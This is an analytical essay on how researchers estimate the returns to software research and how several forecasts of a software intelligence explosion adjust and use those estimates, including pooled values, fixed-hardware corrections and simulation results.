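The last column probably understates r for vision. If we assume that vision has Stockfish's λ and the same fast start, instead of simply dividing by 2.9, r is about 0.8. Even that would require efficiency to have risen twelvefold in the first year, compared with an estimated average of 2.5-fold. The same calculation gives 0.5 for reinforcement learning and 0.4 for linear programming, so the simple division does not understate r for them.

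All three corrections lower r, so the table isn't a balanced sample of possible errors. A slow start or a broader count of researchers would raise r.

Erdil and colleagues report that an apparently small change in how the model treats luck also changes their estimates of λ, β and r substantially. In one version, each unit of research effort has its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel when many people work at once. In another, everyone working at the same moment shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues' standard error for Stockfish covers only the version they chose, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which version is right.

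A more basic problem is that the Jones model sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers, progress would be almost immediate. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't achieve infinite progress in five minutes, since they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which existing software quality limits how much progress extra effort can produce at any moment. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the model harder to estimate. If Trammell is right, even an accurate historical r could be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden, very large expansion of research.

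### Can the fields be pooled?

Forecasting models need a single value of r, which encourages people to combine the fields. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, summarises the results of Erdil and colleagues as returns of about 1.25 "across a range of different domains". With λ set to 0.4, this gives β = 0.32. *GATE* allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in β. If that means a factor of about three in each direction, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.

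The combined value depends heavily on which fields one includes. The simple average of the five central estimates is 1.69, but without SAT solvers it is 1.23. A more careful method gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The following calculation treats each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

| Assumption | Combined r | 90% range | Probability that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
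| All five fields share one r | 1.08 | 0.85 to 1.37 | 70% |
| The four fields other than SAT solvers share one r | 0.97 | 0.76 to 1.25 | 43% |
| r varies between fields, and the forecast is for a new field | 1.36 | 0.6 to 3.1 | 73% |

The apparent precision of the first two rows depends on assuming that r is the same in every field, that each interval is the right width, and that the errors are independent. Stockfish also gets almost two-thirds of the weight in the first row and more than two-thirds in the second, so these pooled values mostly reflect the chess result.

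The assumption of independent errors is the least plausible. If each of n estimates has an independent error of typical size s, and all of them share a further error of size c, the typical error of their average is

√(s²/n + c²)

If s is 50 per cent and c is 30 per cent, averaging four fields gives an error of 39 per cent. Averaging a hundred gives 30 per cent, and adding more fields cannot reduce it further.

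The estimates share several known problems. Chan and colleagues point out that rapid growth in computing power may have made all the estimates for AI too high, while most of them leave out post-training and better tools for AI systems, which would make them too low. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows how large either is, and measuring a fourth or fifth branch of machine learning in the same way wouldn't help.

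Chan and colleagues average the exponents that Ho and Whitfill estimated for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or r = 1.39. These three fields are more relevant to AI than solvers are, but their estimates have more errors in common.

Most of the evidence that r varies between these fields comes from the doubtful SAT figure, since the other four estimates are compatible with a single r. If r really is 3.5 for SAT solvers and 0.8 for Stockfish, returns to research vary about fourfold within software, and AI research could be anywhere in that range or outside it. The average would then not describe any particular field, and the wide range in the last row would be the appropriate forecast.

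### How much confidence each claim deserves

The estimates are precise enough to make some values of r unlikely. A value of about 0.3, as in the American economy, is easy to reconcile with the data only for linear programming, whose distribution puts about 9 per cent of the probability below 0.3. For reinforcement learning that probability is below 5 per cent, and for Stockfish the estimate is 3.5 standard errors from 0.3. No single correction in the table above takes a field below 0.5. Reaching 0.3 would require combining two of them, for example doubling the input growth of vision and also dividing by Stockfish's overshoot.

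This conclusion applies only when r measures the return to research input as a whole. With computing power fixed, Ho and Whitfill's correction lowers the OpenAI estimate to 0.32, about the same as the estimate for the whole economy.

It remains unclear whether r is above or below one for AI research. In the pooling table, the probability ranges from 43 to 73 per cent, although every row uses estimates from the same five fields. Tadepalli's simulation, which uses company staff instead of authors, falls in the middle, at 56 per cent for the return to efficiency. Chan and colleagues read the central estimates for AI as suggesting "radical acceleration after full automation", while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill conclude from the same numbers only that an explosion is hard to rule out. Their reading is better, because two of the three intervals include one and all three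 leave out the errors described above.

Settling the question would take much better data. If the true value were 1.2, an estimate would need an error of about 11 per cent or less for its 90 per cent interval to exclude one. Even Stockfish's error of 18 per cent is too large, and the error for vision is nearly twice that. A true value of 2 or 0.5 would be much easier to distinguish from one.

The speed of any acceleration is even less certain, because it depends on λ − β, and the separate exponents are much harder to estimate than their ratio. For vision, the 90 per cent interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. If r is fixed at its median of 1.44, each doubling of efficiency in a closed loop could take anywhere from 93 to 29 per cent as long as the one before. People might take several doublings to notice the acceleration at 93 per cent, whereas at 29 per cent it would be almost over after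 three.

The two pooled models differ in the same way. Their values of r are similar, at 1.25 and 1.39, but each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 6 per cent with *GATE*'s exponents and by about 31 per cent with those of Chan and colleagues. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With *GATE*'s exponents and the same starting point, that speed-up would take more than six years. Most of the difference comes from λ, which is 0.4 in *GATE* and 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' model, and neither value comes from data that can identify it.

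### The dispute over false precision

Some critics think calculations like this do harm by making guesses look like measurements. The fullest version of this argument is in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a LessWrong post about a forecast by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The forecast uses r and several much more speculative inputs, such as how far learning algorithms could improve beyond the human brain.

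One reader accepted that the model was simple but thought it looked more rigorous than the evidence justified. In the paper, for instance, better data could make learning at least 3 times and perhaps 300 times as efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure wasn't three thousand or three million, and found nothing in the paper that ruled those out. They expected most people to see the equations and the simulation, skip the caveats, and greatly overestimate how much was known. Another commenter compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits from a side length known only to within 10 per cent.

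Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper gave its results to one significant figure. He agreed that readers could easily overestimate the evidence, removed the word "exactly" from the description of the paper's forecasts, and added further qualifications. But he defended the use of explicit numbers because writing down the assumptions lets other people see them, change them and work out what follows. He thought that leaving out the simulation would have made the predictions worse, since they would have relied on the same guesses without showing them.

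The estimates of r support both sides of the question of whether r exceeds one. Erdil and colleagues give an interval of 1.279 to 6.897 for SAT solvers, but it rests on an assumed rate of efficiency growth. The third decimal place is meaningless, and the first digit is doubtful. A reader who saw only the interval would reasonably think someone had measured twenty years of progress in SAT solvers and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that r was above one.

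But because Erdil and colleagues stated the two-year doubling time and its source, anyone can substitute a slower one, which lowers the naive estimate from 4.2 to 1.8. Nobody could correct a general remark that returns in SAT solving seem high in this way. Rough numbers are more useful than none when readers can trace them to their inputs, and the harm the critics describe comes mostly from quoting the result without the inputs. The probabilities at the start of this section also need to be read with their inputs, since the 85 per cent for vision becomes 40 per cent if research input grew one and a half times as fast as the author count.

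## How forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use the estimates

Since March 2025, four forecasting papers have used values of r from Erdil and colleagues or from Ho and Whitfill, with almost no new measurements. The forecasters chose which fields' estimates to use, adjusted them for a future in which AI does the research, and put the results into a model.

### Which fields the forecasters keep

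Most forecasts no longer use the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, the only one below one among the original five fields. Epoch AI gave it the most weight in 2024. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) mentions it but starts from the estimate for computer vision, as does *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Tom Houlden). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the wider economy, still uses the Stockfish estimate.

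| Forecast | Fields | r taken from the studies | r in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | mainly vision | 1.4 | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | vision | 1.4 | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| *GATE* | several, including vision and chess | about 1.25 | 1.25 for labour, 0.44 for money |
| Chan and colleagues | vision, reinforcement learning, language | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.39 |

The forecasters disagree about which data are best. Davidson and Houlden describe the vision estimate as the best-quality evidence on r, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* describes Stockfish as having "by far the best data". Both estimates come from the same study, which has 255 measurements of progress for Stockfish but only one average growth rate for vision, so Epoch AI is right about quality. The better argument for using the vision estimate is that it is more relevant, because image classifiers, like language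 models, are neural networks that researchers train at great expense.

Language models are even more relevant, because Eth and Davidson expect them to be the most likely basis for automated researchers. In early 2025, however, they had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for vision. Ho and Whitfill later published an estimate of 1.89, which is consistent with this.

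The figure of 1.25 in *GATE* is harder to trace. Epoch AI attributes it to Erdil and colleagues, but none of their five central estimates is 1.25, and *GATE* doesn't derive it. The estimates for the two fields *GATE* names, vision and chess, average 1.13. The closest match is the average for the four fields other than SAT solvers, 1.23. A reader who sees only 1.25 can't tell that the estimates for vision and chess lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

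The simulations in *GATE* also do not use 1.25 directly, because their research input is money. Epoch AI takes a λ of 0.4 from Stockfish and divides it by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. It then assumes that 1 per cent more spending buys only about 0.35 per cent more research labour, which lowers λ to 0.14 but does not change β. (The paper's table of parameters lists a λ of 0.0625, but its other constants match 0.14.) The return to spending is 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, so doubling spending eventually makes software about 1.35 times as efficient. The 1.25 would apply to a closed loop only if AI labour grew without costing more.

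### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4 before they allow for fixed hardware. They reach this range by raising the estimate for computer vision, although the range resembles the spread of estimates across the fields. Combining improvements in training with later ones, such as fine-tuning and faster text generation, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might plausibly double it again. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power would stop growing.

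They defend such high values by noting that Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors, though they think these figures may be too high.

Davidson and Houlden put a number on every step:

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
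| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labour. If developers use a doubling of training efficiency to produce a more capable model, the benefit is equivalent to doubling the number of copies of the old model more than once. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden choose 2.

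The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of progress in computer vision. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in the study by Erdil and Besiroglu, but every 16 months when OpenAI measured the computing power needed to match AlexNet. Davidson and Houlden prefer the slower rate because OpenAI's measurement holds performance fixed. However, AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards, and easy targets make progress look slower, so the adjustment may be too large.

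For the last step, the forecasts assume that software can become about ten orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches a limit, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain until it is zero at the limit. Three tenfold gains by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5.

The result is close to the starting value only because a 2.9-fold increase and a 3.4-fold reduction nearly cancel. Without the adjustment for capabilities, r would be about 0.6.

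Davidson and Houlden's reduction for experiments is also smaller than their model would normally imply. Labour and computing power contribute equally to research in that model, so if both had grown at the same rate, holding computing power fixed would halve r and the final figure would be about 0.8. They cut r by only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Training runs grew as computing power did, so researchers couldn't run more of these experiments. In effect, Davidson and Houlden assume that the supply of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers.

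### What happens without capability gains

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate r for runtime efficiency alone, which is what the simplest threshold argument requires. If developers scale up a model and its training data together, training compute grows with the square of the model's size. A fourfold reduction in training compute may therefore only halve the compute needed to run the model, though the reduction could be as large as fourfold. This lowers the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 1. Other techniques, such as removing unneeded parameters or storing numbers less precisely, raise it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if capabilities don't improve.

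But the appendix omits the last three reductions in the table. Applying them would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so runtime efficiency alone would not sustain an acceleration. The case for an acceleration would then depend on how much extra research a more capable model can do, which is the least certain conversion in the calculation.

Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling of training efficiency is worth one doubling of the research workforce, half the value that Davidson and Houlden chose. They call this assumption potentially questionable and say it could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They also make no reduction for fixed computing power. Their 1.39 is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but largely by coincidence.

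### What the simulations give

Davidson and Houlden treat every value of r between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. They report a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. This follows from the chosen limits, because 58 per cent of the range lies above one on that scale.

The forecasts combine r with three other uncertain inputs. The first is how much full automation immediately speeds up software progress, which ranges from 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The second is how much further software can then improve, which ranges from 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The third, p, plays the role of λ when only labour grows, and ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. The forecasts also assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months and that software accounts for half of AI progress, so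 two years of software progress count as one year of AI progress.

In the simulations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years do. For four months, the chances are about 40 and 10 per cent respectively.

To see how much r matters, one can run their equations with every other input at its median. This puts the limit 11 years of AI progress away, or 88 doublings of software.

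| r at the start | AI progress in the first year after automation |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | about 10 years |
| 3.6 | 11 years (the assumed limit) |

A constant eightfold speed-up would give four years of progress. With r at its central value of 1.2, the feedback loop adds only about five months to that, because r falls below one after roughly 15 doublings. The central forecast therefore depends more on the size of the initial jump than on whether r is slightly above one.

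The upper end of the forecast is much more sensitive to the model's assumptions. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually from today's level. Because this version starts before full automation, they left out the last reduction in r, which raised the median r to 1.7, and they moved the limit further away. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results.

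### Choosing 0.83, 1.2 or 1.9

Chan and colleagues assume no initial jump. They start from an estimate that software improvements already double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress is ten times faster than at the start after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

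This holds only if r stays where it is and nothing else slows the research. It also depends on a λ of 1.40, which economists would consider too high. In the Jones model, the length of each doubling relative to the one before is

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

If r stays at 1.39, reducing λ to one would delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months. Reducing λ to 0.3, the median Davidson and Houlden use, would delay it to about six years.

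The next table uses the formula to show how long a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took one month. It covers three values of r: the estimate for Stockfish, Davidson and Houlden's median, and the estimate for language models. At r = 1, the gain would take ten months.

| r | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (Stockfish) | 12.2 months | 20.6 months | 28.6 months |
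| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 8.6 months | 6.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.9 (language models) | 6.7 months | 3.4 months | 2.7 months |

If λ is 0.3, using the estimate from language models instead of the one from chess roughly halves the time the gain takes. If λ is 1.4, it cuts the time by a factor of more than ten. The data barely constrain λ, so people who disagree about which field to trust may be making very different forecasts or fairly similar ones.

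Software can still improve rapidly when r is below one. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. They compare this very roughly with today's yearly gains from software and hardware together.

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether training and runtime efficiency have similar returns. They also note that economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth in an intelligence explosion. Counts of researchers could be wrong in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields they include. (The supplement describes Ho and Whitfill's input as the number of authors, but they counted papers.)

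### Past progress came with growing computing power

Every historical estimate for machine learning comes from a period when researchers had more computing power each year. Eth and Davidson discuss the possibility that much of the progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, rather than from the extra researchers. If so, holding hardware fixed could remove most of the gains that forecasts use r to predict.

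Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Some research, such as work on prompts or on the software that lets a model use tools, also needs few large experiments. They think these workarounds may be enough but still treat the objection as an open question.

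The forecasters disagree about how much to subtract. Eth and Davidson roughly halve r. The two reductions for fixed hardware in Davidson and Houlden multiply it by 0.42, and Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. Any of these corrections would put the estimates for both vision and language models below one:

| Correction for fixed hardware | Vision (1.44) | Language models (1.89) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 1.89 |
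| Eth and Davidson | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A forecast of acceleration must therefore either include gains that the historical estimates leave out or argue that the corrections are too large. Davidson and Houlden include such gains. Chan and colleagues apply no correction in their calculation, though they list computing power as a separate obstacle and call the evidence on it mixed. They cite *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* for the finding that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

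Even these corrections assume that extra labour always helps. If labour and experiments are complements, any acceleration would be temporary. In a passage quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

Eth and Davidson suggest studying whether past advances such as the Transformer depended on rapidly growing hardware. Chan and colleagues cite the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as one reason the historical estimates of r could be too high, but they also list omissions that could make the estimates too low.
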